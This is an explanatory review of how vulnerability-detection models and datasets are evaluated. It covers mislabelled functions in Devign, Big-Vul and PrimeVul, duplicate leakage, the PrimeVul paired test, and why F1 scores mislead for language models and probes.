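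Checking these explanations, or the labels, is difficult because the Chromium and Debian functions have no patch identifiers. Sejfia, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection*, asked ReVeal's developers for the identifiers and learned that an error during data collection had left them out. Without them, a researcher cannot easily look up the patch behind a label, sort the functions by date, or keep all the functions from one patch together when splitting the data into training and test sets. *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (2024) excluded ReVeal for this reason, since it needed to trace flaws back through each project's history.

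As with CodeXGLUE's version of Devign, a random split can put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. In ReVeal, these include the old and fixed versions of a function, which may differ by a single line.

### Flaws spread over several functions

Sejfia and colleagues examined how well detectors find a complete vulnerability that involves more than one function. One example is CVE-2014-3647, a Linux flaw that let the user of a virtual machine crash the system. Several functions could load an invalid address for the next instruction, and others failed to recover properly from the resulting error. A developer warned about only one of these functions could leave the system open to attack.

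Sejfia and colleagues could not trace the Chromium and Debian patches, so they tested the ReVeal model on the FFmpeg and QEMU functions from Devign. Of the 6,195 patches that fixed vulnerabilities, 1,587 changed more than one function. The researchers set aside 210 of these that appeared to make the same independent repair in several places. The other 1,377, or 22% of all patches, fixed flaws that spanned several functions. These flaws accounted for 55% of the vulnerable functions.

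ReVeal's code shuffled functions individually, so about 95% of the multi-function vulnerabilities had some functions in the training set and others in the test set. A developer looking for a vulnerability would not already know that some of its functions were vulnerable. Sejfia and colleagues retrained the model with all of each vulnerability's functions in the same set, and counted a vulnerability as found only if the model flagged every one of them.

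| How the data was split | Single-function flaws found | Multi-function flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| By function | 92% | 77% |
| By complete flaw | 91% | 66% |

These figures look high because the model flagged most of the functions. With the original split, its precision was only 49% in data where almost half of the functions are vulnerable, which implies that it also flagged roughly three-quarters of the non-vulnerable ones. The model would find a much smaller share of the flaws if a developer set it to flag fewer functions.

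### Real-Vul: scanning whole projects

ReVeal includes the neighbours of vulnerable functions, but not the many files that never needed a security patch. Real-Vul, the dataset introduced in *Revisiting the Performance*, includes these files. It covers ten complete C and C++ projects, including Chromium, Linux and OpenSSL, and contains 5,528 vulnerable functions. It labels the other functions "uncertain" instead of clean, and removes any that are identical to a known vulnerable one. The earliest 80% of the fixed vulnerabilities are used for training and the latest 20% for testing.

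The researchers first ran each detector on the dataset its developers had used, then on Real-Vul. Finally, they retrained each one on Real-Vul with equal numbers of vulnerable and uncertain functions. The table gives the F1 scores for three of their four detectors. LineVul is CodeBERT fine-tuned to find vulnerabilities, and DeepWukong is another graph-based detector.

| Detector | Original dataset | Real-Vul | Real-Vul after retraining |
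|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 93% | 2% | 2% |
| LineVul | 90% | 2% | 20% |
| ReVeal | 38% | 17% | 36% |

ReVeal started with the lowest score and lost the least, possibly because its own dataset was already closer to real conditions. Its precision fell from 29% to 10%, while its recall rose from 59% to 80%. Retraining on the full, unbalanced data lowered its F1 to 3%. DeepWukong and LineVul found no vulnerabilities after the same retraining, but both still had an accuracy of 99%.

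The exact figures are unreliable because some contradict each other. The Real-Vul study reports 320,128 false alarms for ReVeal, but with 1,110 vulnerable functions in the test set, a precision of 10% would mean only about 8,000. ReVeal's recovery to 36% is also doubtful. Combined with the reported accuracy of 91%, that figure would require about 6% of the test functions to be vulnerable, but the share is 2% or less according to the dataset's counts.

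The researchers also added dead code (lines that don't affect what a program does) to the vulnerable training examples. LineVul's F1 rose from 20% to 46%, but ReVeal's rose only from 36% to 38%. This suggests that LineVul had relied heavily on particular words in the code, as the token-based detectors had in 2020.

A newer test supports the finding that these detectors do badly on unfamiliar code. Lu and Lagaisse collected 200 Linux and Chromium vulnerabilities disclosed from May 2025 onward, along with the other functions in the affected files, 13,326 functions in total. They trained ReVeal and LineVul on four older datasets and got F1 scores between 3.5% and 8.7%. A detector that flagged every function would have scored about 4%. The version of ReVeal trained on Devign came close to flagging everything. It caught 99% of the vulnerable functions, but only 2% of the functions it flagged were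 vulnerable.

ReVeal, LineVul and the detectors from the 2020 experiments all predate current language models. Lu and Lagaisse also tested four language models, two of them specialised in code, and none scored above 5.5%. But these were small open models from 2024 and early 2025 with no extra training in detecting vulnerabilities, so their scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

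## How many vulnerability labels are wrong

Two audits of Devign's labels produced very different accuracy estimates. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, checked 70 functions labelled vulnerable and judged 80% of the labels correct. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked 50 and judged 24% correct.

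The samples are small, but chance cannot explain a gap this large. With 56 correct labels out of 70, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct labels in the whole dataset is about 69% to 88%. With 12 out of 50, it is about 14% to 37%. A third audit, *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), found real vulnerabilities in 47 of 100 functions. This result falls between the other two, with an interval of about 38% to 57%.

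### Why the audits disagree

The auditors used different definitions of a correct label. Croft and colleagues checked whether the changed lines in a function were relevant to the reported flaw, and they counted doubtful cases as correct. Ding and colleagues accepted a label only if the function was a security risk by itself. For example, the FFmpeg function `wma_decode_init` calls `init_vlc`, which contained a flaw. Ding and colleagues counted such callers as harmless, and they say the earlier audit counted them as vulnerable.

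This difference explains only part of the gap. In Ding and colleagues' sample, 18% of the functions were part of flaws spread over several functions. Counting all of these as correct would raise their share of correct labels from 24% to 42%, still about half of the 80% in the other audit.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the commits fixed security flaws. Ding and colleagues found that 58% of the functions were unrelated to security, usually because the whole commit was. Croft and colleagues attributed only five of their 70 labels to misidentified fixes, while Risse and colleagues found 27 such labels in 100. Devign doesn't include CVE numbers, so an auditor often has to work out from a short commit message what the programmer was fixing.

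Experts can disagree about the same function. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared two of the audits on 70 functions from the Big-Vul dataset that both had checked. The verdicts matched for 77% of the functions, compared with about 49% expected by chance.

Big-Vul starts from public CVE reports and follows their links to the fixing commits. CVEfixes works similarly, and DiverseVul draws on security issue trackers. All three label the changed functions automatically. D2A instead uses static-analyser warnings that disappear after a bug fix. SVEN is much smaller and was labelled by hand. The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels judged correct in each audit. The figures in the second column come from Yizheng Chen and colleagues, who built DiverseVul, and Ding and colleagues cite them alongside their own.

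| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Yizheng Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | – | – | 94% | – |
| DiverseVul | – | 60% | – | 65% |
| CVEfixes | – | 51.7% | – | – |
| Big-Vul | 54.3% | 25% | – | 39% |
| Devign | 80% | – | 24% | 47% |
| D2A | 28.6% | – | – | – |

Audits of Devign found that at least one in five of its labels was wrong. Croft and colleagues thought Devign had more accurate labels than Big-Vul and D2A because security researchers had reviewed its commits, but Ding and colleagues considered that review highly inaccurate.

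### Where the errors come from

Some labels are wrong because a commit that fixes a security flaw also contains unrelated edits. In one FFmpeg commit, the flagged line only replaced a number with a named constant of the same value. *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Chrome in which the method `SetDeviceCredentials` became `RegisterForDevicePolicy`. Big-Vul labels the old version vulnerable, with a weakness in how it manages system resources. The paper also reports nine Big-Vul functions labelled vulnerable whose code had not changed.

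The repair does require clean-up edits, even though the functions they change were harmless. Suppose a programmer fixes a buffer overflow by giving a function a new input for the size of the buffer. The commit must then change every function that calls it to supply that size, and all of those callers get the label "vulnerable".

Sometimes the commit is not a security fix. Ding and colleagues found QEMU commits with messages such as "remove ad-hoc leak checking code" among those Devign treats as fixes. In Big-Vul, many errors come from Chromium, which supplies 36% of the vulnerable functions. Chromium's code isn't natively hosted on GitHub, and Croft and colleagues found that most links from its vulnerability reports led to the wrong changes. D2A's errors are mostly false alarms from the static analyser, which placed over 97% of the warnings in its least reliable class.

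A flaw may also involve several functions, none of which is clearly vulnerable alone. One QEMU commit addressed a denial-of-service attack that made the program call a receiving function repeatedly. The commit also changed `qio_channel_websock_encode`, which only shifts some values around. Ding and colleagues counted the function's "vulnerable" label as wrong, although changing it was part of the repair.

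The next table shows the share of wrong labels that the auditors attributed to each of the first three causes. They used different names for the categories, so the rows match only roughly.

| Dataset and audit | Misidentified fix | Clean-up edit | Unrelated edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign, Croft and colleagues | 36% | 21% | 43% |
| Devign, Risse and colleagues | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Big-Vul, Croft and colleagues | 47% | 28% | 25% |
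| Big-Vul, Risse and colleagues | 21% | 48% | 31% |
| DiverseVul, Risse and colleagues | 3% | 66% | 31% |
| D2A, Croft and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are rough, and the first row is based on only 14 wrong labels. Still, nearly all of the DiverseVul commits were real security fixes, so choosing commits more carefully would hardly help. The hard part is telling which of the changed functions had the flaw.

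These audits examined only functions labelled vulnerable. Undiscovered flaws among the "clean" functions are harder to count. One sign of them is identical code labelled vulnerable in one place and clean in another. Devign has such conflicts because programmers made the same fix on two parallel branches of a project but described it as a security fix on only one. Croft and colleagues found conflicting labels in less than 1% of Devign and Big-Vul. But this check misses flawed functions that have no identical copy labelled vulnerable, and an earlier study by the same group found at least twice as many hidden vulnerabilities as known ones in its data.

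Combining datasets reveals more conflicts. Zhang and Chen compared Big-Vul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, a newer dataset with stricter labelling rules. Of the 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable in at least one of them, 2,707 (10.5%) are also labelled "not vulnerable".

A detector can lose points for flagging a real flaw in code that was wrongly labeled harmless. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026), which classifies commits instead of functions, found that 7.6% of a random sample of commits labeled harmless were mislabeled. The share was higher among commits counted as false alarms, so the models were probably right about some of them.

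### A perfect detector with a poor score

Suppose a test set has 100 functions labelled vulnerable, of which only 24 are, and 100 clean functions with correct labels. A perfect detector flags only the 24. Its precision is 100%, but the other 76 functions labelled vulnerable count as misses, so its recall is 24% and its F1 is 0.39. A program that flags all 200 functions has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67.

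If a share *s* of the "vulnerable" labels is correct and all the clean labels are, a perfect detector scores:

$$F_1=\frac{2s}{1+s}$$

In a test set with equal numbers of each label, a perfect detector's F1 score is below 0.67 whenever fewer than half of the "vulnerable" labels are correct. Risse and colleagues found that 47% of these labels were correct in Devign, which would give a perfect detector a score of 0.64. The 80% that Croft and colleagues found would give it 0.89.

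When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the language model StarCoder2 on Devign, it flagged nearly every function as vulnerable, and its recall was 99.8%. Its F1 was 63%, higher than five of the seven other detectors they compared with their own, including CodeBERT at 41%. Because Devign's base rate is high, a detector could get this score by flagging nearly everything even if all the labels were correct, but wrong labels make it harder for a good detector to do better.

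Croft and colleagues trained the detector LineVul on each dataset and tested it on the functions they had checked. When they corrected the labels, precision fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on Big-Vul and 80% on D2A. Recall did not change significantly.

All the test functions had originally been labelled vulnerable, so every alarm counted as correct until the labels were fixed. The falls in precision therefore show that 29%, 50% and 80% of the alarms were for mislabelled functions. Mislabelled functions made up a slightly smaller share of the samples (20%, 46% and 71%), so LineVul was at least as likely to flag a mislabelled function as a vulnerable one, as one would expect from a detector trained on the same kinds of wrong labels.

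### Duplicates

Duplicates shared between the training and test sets can also inflate scores. Croft and colleagues counted a function as a duplicate if another function with the same label was nearly identical. They measured the effect with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes all four outcomes into account:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{A\,C\,V\,S}}$$

Here the detector flags *A* functions and clears *C*, while *V* functions are labelled vulnerable and *S* are labelled not vulnerable. An MCC of 1 means perfect agreement with the labels, and 0 means the detector does no better than guessing. The last two columns show LineVul's MCC before and after the researchers removed the shared duplicates.

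| Dataset | Duplicates | MCC with duplicates | MCC without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 17% | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Devign | 10% | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| Juliet | 84% | 0.909 | 0.814 |
| D2A | 98% | 0.774 | 0.141 |

D2A's score fell by 82%, and LineVul's recall on it dropped from 63% to 5%. D2A adds another copy of a function each time the analyser flags a different line in it, so each distinct function has 57 duplicates on average. Two of its six projects, FFmpeg and Libav, also share much of their code because one began as a copy of the other. Many of Juliet's artificial programs are slight variations of the same example. Croft and colleagues found no wrong labels in their Juliet sample, so a dataset can have accurate labels and still give inflated scores.

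Big-Vul's score hardly changed, but this check left out copies with opposite labels, such as the old and fixed versions of a function. *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) included them in its study of VulSpot, a new dataset of functions from CVE fixes. With a random split, 57% of the vulnerable test functions in C and C++ had a near-duplicate in the training set, and for 50% it was their own fixed version. Keeping all the functions from a commit in the same set reduced the 57% to 16%. A detector that relies on resemblance would tend to get the fixed versions wrong, so this kind of duplicate could lower a score as well as raise it.

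### Manual checks and strict filters

Checking labels by hand works best but takes a long time. Risse and colleagues spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions. At that rate, checking the 10,900 functions that Big-Vul labels vulnerable would take about 5,450 hours. SVEN's labels are 94% accurate, but it has only 1,606 functions, half of them vulnerable, and covers nine types of weakness. Ouchebara and Dupont consider datasets of this size large enough to test a model but too small to train one.

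Strict automatic rules take less work than manual review. PrimeVul includes a function as vulnerable only if there is good evidence that it was the flawed one, for example because it was the only function the commit changed. In samples from the dataset, 86% to 92% of the labels were correct, but rules like these also discard many real vulnerabilities.

VulSpot gives each vulnerable function a confidence level of high, medium or low, so users can decide how strict to be. In its C and C++ data, 81% of the vulnerable functions are rated high. Ouchebara and Dupont have not yet checked by hand how accurate the labels are at each level.

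### Training on noisy labels

Wrong labels do less harm in training than in testing. In *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models*, Le and Babar (2024) studied D2A's labels for OpenSSL and FFmpeg, using whole files instead of functions. They checked 68 automatically labelled commits from each project and found evidence of a security fix in 22 from OpenSSL and 43 from FFmpeg. Even so, adding D2A's files to human-labelled training data improved average MCC by about 10%. They used only human-labelled vulnerable files for testing, so the improvement does not come from matching D2A's mistakes.

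OpenSSL's MCC rose the most, by 22%. Recall rose from 37% to 71%, while precision fell from 83% to 62%. The project had only 141 vulnerable files with human labels, compared with 1,733 from D2A. If 32% of D2A's labels were right, D2A would still supply about 555 real examples, nearly four times as many as the human labels did. Noisy data is probably less useful when reliable data is plentiful. On FFmpeg, where the two sets were similar in size, training on D2A's labels alone gave worse results than training on the human labels.

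Le and Babar also tried to remove the noise automatically. The best method, Confident Learning, trains a model on reliable data and drops the files labelled vulnerable that the model scores as most likely to be safe. This raised the MCC of the combined models by a further 5%, using on average less than half of D2A's files. But the method made many mistakes. In a sample of 68 OpenSSL files that it kept, 56 were not vulnerable. In a sample of 68 FFmpeg files that it removed, 47 were vulnerable.

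Cheng and colleagues' detector, SPLVD, starts training on the functions it finds easiest and gradually adds harder ones. The idea is that mislabelled functions tend to look hard, so they have less influence early on. This raised F1 by 2.4 points on Big-Vul, 3.6 on Devign and 2.0 on ReVeal. Cheng and colleagues first removed duplicates and inconsistent labels but did not recheck the remaining test labels by hand, so some of the gain could come from predicting wrong labels more accurately.

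### Filtering with language models

A language model can judge from the commit message and code change whether an edit fixes a vulnerability. For the CleanVul dataset, a model scores each change from 0 (no vulnerability) to 4 (very likely), according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025). This filters out changes such as test updates and reorganised code. Ouchebara and Dupont cite an accuracy of 90.6% for CleanVul and 94% for TitanVul, a newer dataset that also uses language models. They object that the method is expensive and that a model may give different answers for the same change.

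Some code changes may not contain enough information for any reader to label them correctly. *Mono* (2025) calls these "undecidable patches" and gives the example of subtle logic errors that lead to memory corruption. Its software uses a language model to read related material, such as pull requests, and traces how data moves through the project. It then filters out the patches that remain unclear.

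### Checking labels by running the code

Zhang and Chen's system, VulValidate, used Claude Opus 5 agents to rebuild old versions of each program and look for an input that triggered the suspected flaw. It then ran the same input on the version after the fix.

For example, one commit to the compression library zstd fixed CVE-2019-11922 and changed four functions, all of which Big-Vul labels vulnerable. In three of them, the programmer had only added debugging messages. The agent found an input that made the old version write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, while the fixed version returned an error. It traced the write to the fourth function, `ZSTD_buildCTable`, and rejected the other three labels after running those functions without a fault.

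The agents examined all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in the three datasets, at a cost of about $60,000.

| Dataset | Confirmed | Label rejected | Undecided or not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 40% | 43% | 16% |
| DiverseVul | 56% | 11% | 34% |
| PrimeVul | 92% | 1% | 6% |

Zhang and Chen reviewed 581 of these decisions without knowing what the agents concluded. They agreed with at least 90% of the sampled confirmations and at least 92% of the sampled rejections in each dataset. The agents' verdicts on Big-Vul matched those of Risse and colleagues about as often as the two human audits matched each other.

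A confirmation means only that the function has some flaw, which may not be the one in the CVE report. This accounts for many of the disagreements with Risse and colleagues, who had rejected labels when the reported flaw was in another function. Because failing to trigger a flaw does not prove that a function is safe, the agents could reject a label only if they showed that the suspicious code had run and explained why it was harmless. Otherwise the case stayed undecided.

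When Zhang and Chen rescored five existing detectors with the corrected labels, F1 fell by 4 to 27 points on Big-Vul and by 5 to 9 on DiverseVul. On Big-Vul, LineVul's precision dropped from 91% to 47% and its F1 from 86% to 59%. Retraining it on corrected labels raised its F1 to 66%. But when they left the rejected functions out of the test, the retrained version did worse than the original, 71% against 79%. The gain had come from no longer flagging those functions, and the retrained detector found fewer of the confirmed vulnerabilities.

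The corrected collection contains 15,890 distinct vulnerable functions and 521,701 labelled "not vulnerable". The agents tested only functions originally labelled vulnerable, so they checked fewer than 7,000 of those now labelled "not vulnerable". The researchers removed duplicates and conflicts from the rest but kept the old labels, so these functions may still include undiscovered flaws.

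## PrimeVul: telling a vulnerable function from its fixed version

PrimeVul is a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign C and C++ functions. Ding and colleagues released it in 2024 after finding many wrong labels in older datasets. It is best known for its paired test, in which a model must flag a vulnerable function but not its fixed version. Language models have done badly on this test, even when their F1 scores on the same functions look fairly good.

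### Stricter labels and a split by date

Ding and colleagues started with security fixes from four older datasets, including Big-Vul and DiverseVul. They left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security. They labelled a function vulnerable only if the fixing commit changed no other function, or if the flaw's description in the National Vulnerability Database, which adds expert analysis to CVE entries, named the function. A description that named only the file also counted if the commit changed just one function in that file.

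These rules are meant to keep out harmless functions like `is_video` in the invented video-player commit. That commit would fail the first rule because it changed two functions. The flawed `read_title` could still enter the dataset under the second rule, but only if its name appeared in the database.

Ding and colleagues checked samples by hand and found 86% of the labels correct under the first rule and 92% under the second. The benign functions are the fixed versions and the unchanged functions from the same commits. About 3% of the functions are vulnerable, compared with 46% in Devign.

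To remove duplicates from PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues deleted all spaces and line breaks before comparing functions. DiverseVul was deduplicated without this step, and 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions still had a copy in the training set, compared with 12.7% in Big-Vul and 18.9% in CVEfixes.

PrimeVul also splits its data by date. The oldest 80% of the functions are for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing. All functions from one commit go in the same set.

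### Missed flaws at a fixed false-alarm rate

Ding and colleagues argue that developers care most about how many flaws a tool finds before its false alarms become unmanageable, and that F1 hides this. Their Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S), where lower is better, is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector misses when it may flag at most 0.5% of the benign ones. The scoring software raises the detector's alarm threshold until false alarms fall to that level.

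The test set has 25,216 benign and 695 vulnerable functions, so the limit allows 126 false alarms. After training on PrimeVul, CodeBERT had a VD-S of 88.78%, which means it found about 78 of the vulnerable functions. About 38% of its alarms were correct. CodeBERT did better than random guessing, which would miss 99.5% of the vulnerable functions, but a developer relying on it would still miss nearly nine in ten.

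A team with more time to check false alarms could set a limit higher than 0.5%. The score requires a probability for every function, which makes it awkward to use with chat models that answer only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable".

### The paired test

For the paired test, Ding and colleagues matched vulnerable functions with their fixed versions and kept pairs that share at least 80% of their text. This gave 5,480 pairs, 564 of them in the test set. Many later studies use a version with 435 test pairs. The model classifies each function separately, so a pair has four possible outcomes.

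| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct | Flagged | Cleared |
| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Both cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Reversed | Cleared | Flagged |

A detector might learn that functions handling network data or images often have flaws. This would help it on ordinary test data but not on pairs, because both versions of the function do the same job.

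Risse and Böhme had already built a smaller set of pairs, VulnPatchPairs, for *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023). They also rewrote functions without changing what the code does, for example by renaming variables, and detectors did worse on the rewritten versions. Training on one kind of rewriting helped with that kind but not with others, which suggests that the detectors relied on details unrelated to the flaw. But VulnPatchPairs takes its functions from Devign, and Ding and colleagues judged only 36% of Devign's "vulnerable" labels correct.

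### A guesser that ignores the code

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, compare real models with a simple guesser. It flags every function with the same probability *p*, whatever the code contains, and judges the two functions in a pair independently. It flags both with probability *p* × *p*. To get the pair right, it must flag the vulnerable version, with probability *p*, and clear the fixed one, with probability 1 − *p*. The reversed outcome has the same probability:

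$$\text{pair-correct}=\text{reversed}=p(1-p)$$

The guesser does best at *p* = 0.5, where it gets 25% of the pairs right. A guesser that flags every function, or none, gets no pairs right.

F1 behaves differently. The guesser flags equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions on average, so its precision is ½. Its recall is *p*, because it flags that share of the vulnerable functions. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives:

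$$F_1=\frac{2\times\frac12\times p}{\frac12+p}=\frac{2p}{1+2p}$$

F1 rises with *p*, from 0.50 for a coin flip to 0.67 for a guesser that flags everything, so the guesser with the best F1 gets no pairs right. In *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026) saw this in practice when they re-ran several detectors that look up known vulnerabilities before giving a verdict. With one of these detectors, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.67 on PrimeVul's pairs and a pair-correct score of 0.00.

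Cichoń and Dmitruk also calculate a net score, the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs. The guesser averages zero at any value of *p*. A model that recognises the repair should score above zero, even if it flags too many or too few functions.

### Early results

In the first tests on PrimeVul, models scored far lower than they had on older data. Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, on Big-Vul. Its F1 score was 68.26% on Big-Vul's test set but 3.09% on PrimeVul.

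| Training data | Test data | F1 | VD-S (flaws missed) | Pair-correct | Both cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Big-Vul | 68.26% | 69.14% | 35.23% | 20.61% |
| Big-Vul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 96.83% | 0.89% | 97.70% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 89.64% | 2.30% | 88.30% |

On PrimeVul's full test set, the model trained on Big-Vul had a lower F1 than it would have had by flagging every function as vulnerable, which gives about 5%. Its accuracy was still 97%, about the same as it would have had by labeling every function as not vulnerable.

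PrimeVul has cleaner labels, fewer duplicates, newer test code and a lower base rate than Big-Vul. Because these all changed at once, it is unclear how much each contributed to the fall, though the low base rate alone would reduce F1. Ding and colleagues tried to improve another small model, UniXcoder, by penalising missed flaws more heavily in training. This raised its F1 from 21% to about 24%, but the model still missed around 90% of the flaws at the 0.5% limit.

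The PrimeVul researchers also tested GPT-4 on the pairs. When they asked it to reason step by step, it labelled both functions correctly in 12.94% of the pairs, compared with 22.70% for random guessing. It scored below random guessing because it gave both functions the same verdict in 79% of the pairs, whereas a coin flip does so in only half. When its verdicts differed, it labelled both functions correctly in 73 pairs and both incorrectly in 47 (8.33% of all pairs), a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. GPT-4 therefore had some ability to recognise a repair, though not much, even though its low score is often taken to mean that it could not tell the versions apart.

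In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) later tested 26 models on single functions from PrimeVul. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 69.5%, followed by GPT-5 at 67.3%. General coding ability did not predict the other models' scores well. Gemma 3 27B scored 62.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 54.5%, although Gemini was far better at working out a program's inputs and outputs (97.2% against Gemma's 41.6%).

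### Sixty-eight models under one protocol

In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk published paired results for 68 models. Seven of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, judged pairs from five published sets (PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul, JitVul and SecLLMHolmes) and a new pooled set. The other 61, open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, judged 1,000 pairs from the pooled set. All the models received the same instructions and had to start with a one-line verdict. They judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

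The seven models got between 6% and 25% of the pairs right, depending on the model and the set. On PrimeVul the range was 7% to 18%. The 61 open models scored between 0% and 27% on the pooled set. The table shows the seven models' results on that set.

| Model | Pair-correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.667 |
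| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.590 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 12.6 | 0.661 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6 | 0.608 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 but ranks fifth on pairs. It flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions and 84% of the fixed ones, or 88% of all functions. A guesser with the same flag rate would have an F1 of 0.64 and get 10% of the pairs right, close to GPT-5.2's 0.67 and 11%. But GPT-5.2 reversed only 1.9% of the pairs, while the guesser would reverse 10%, so it was not simply guessing.

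The formula for F1 can be extended to real models. If a model has flag rate *p* and net score *d* (written as a fraction, so 9.2 points is 0.092), it flags a share *p* + *d*/2 of the vulnerable functions and *p* − *d*/2 of the fixed ones. On a set of pairs, this gives:

$$F_1=\frac{2p+d}{2p+1}$$

For the models in the table, 2*p* ranges from about 0.96 to 1.77, while *d* ranges only from 0.03 to 0.22. F1 therefore varies much more with how often a model flags functions than with how well it recognises a repair. Across all 42 combinations of model and pair set, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions. The correlation between F1 and pair-correct was 0.16, which could be due to chance.

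Plain accuracy avoids this problem on a set of pairs. It equals (1 + *d*)/2, so every guesser scores 50% on average. On the pooled set, GPT-5.2 is about 55% accurate and Grok 4.3 is about 61% accurate.

Pair-correct can also be misleading when a model reverses many pairs. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 but reversed about six times as many, so Opus has a clearly higher net score. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was too close to zero to rule out chance.

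Most models' verdicts seem to depend mainly on the code that the two versions share. Qwen3-Coder gave both versions the same verdict in 86% of pairs. It flagged 48% of all functions as vulnerable, so independent verdicts would have matched in only about half of the pairs. For 64 of the 68 models, the two verdicts matched more often than chance would explain.

Cichoń and Dmitruk checked whether technical details of the test could explain the low scores. Using a language model instead of the original software to read the verdicts changed the typical score by only 0.1 percentage points, though a few models' scores changed by more than ten. Raising the limit on output length from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 improved GPT-5.2's score by about two points, which could be due to chance. They did not test different wordings of the prompt.

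The best open models, with 27 billion parameters, did about as well as Grok 4.3. Seven models with extra security training had net scores between −3 and +4 points, so the extra training had not taught them to tell the versions apart. *MiST* (2026), however, reports that training on additional cybersecurity material improved paired scores. But even a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained specifically on PrimeVul got at most 18.2% of the pairs right in that study.

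### What a probe adds

A language model may compute something useful about a flaw without using it in its verdict. As it reads a function, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the function is vulnerable. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests on six open models, probes gave the vulnerable version a higher score than the fixed one in 81% to 82% of pairs. The models' own verdicts, scored in the same way, reached 50% to 57%, where 50% is chance.

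Much of the probe's success could come from length. The fixed version is longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so always labelling the shorter function vulnerable beats the probe. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore tested 564 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 5%. Probes across 67 models still reached a median of 78%, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word counts. But on 125 pairs where the repair had removed code, the median fell to 55%. The probes had apparently learned to recognise the kind of code that repairs add, rather than to understand the flaw.

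Ranking two versions is also easier than judging one function alone. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained a probe to judge single functions from the activations of newer open models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it judged 60.0% of PrimeVul's paired test functions correctly, getting both functions right in 22.3% of pairs and both wrong in 2.3%. Asking the models for a direct verdict on the same prompt gave accuracy 7 to 9 percentage points lower. The activations therefore contain information that the verdicts do not reflect, but the probe still flagged 40% of the fixed functions as vulnerable. Its accuracy had been 66.2% in cross-validation on older code, and Lbath and Amini think the newer code in the test set explains the drop.

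### The 64% result

*Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports a far higher score for its system, Phoenix, which got 275 of 427 PrimeVul pairs right (64.4%) using models with only 9 and 14 billion parameters.

Phoenix uses three models in sequence. The first receives both versions of a function, with the vulnerable one marked, along with the CVE description and the programmer's commit message, and picks out the relevant code. The second uses this material to write a specification that the fixed version should meet and the vulnerable one should not. The third checks each version separately against the specification.

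The third model never sees the two versions side by side, but it reads the specification, which describes what the repair changed. Without the specification, Phoenix got 19.9% of the pairs right, and it still used excerpts that the first model had chosen by comparing the versions. Wang and Huang deny that this is data leakage. They compare the second step to a security auditor studying a patch, and say that in practice the specification could come from a project's existing tests or security policies. Such a specification may be useful for checking known requirements, but a developer looking for an unknown flaw has no repaired version to study, so the 64.4% is not comparable with scores from systems that see only the code under test.

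Phoenix still got more than a third of the pairs wrong with this help. In one case from the programming language PHP, a loop was supposed to stop when a number fell below zero, but the number's type could not hold negative values. The model identified the check but failed to detect that it could never work. When Kaniewski and colleagues gave a detector the relevant background knowledge directly instead of making it search, it still got only 51% of the pairs right.

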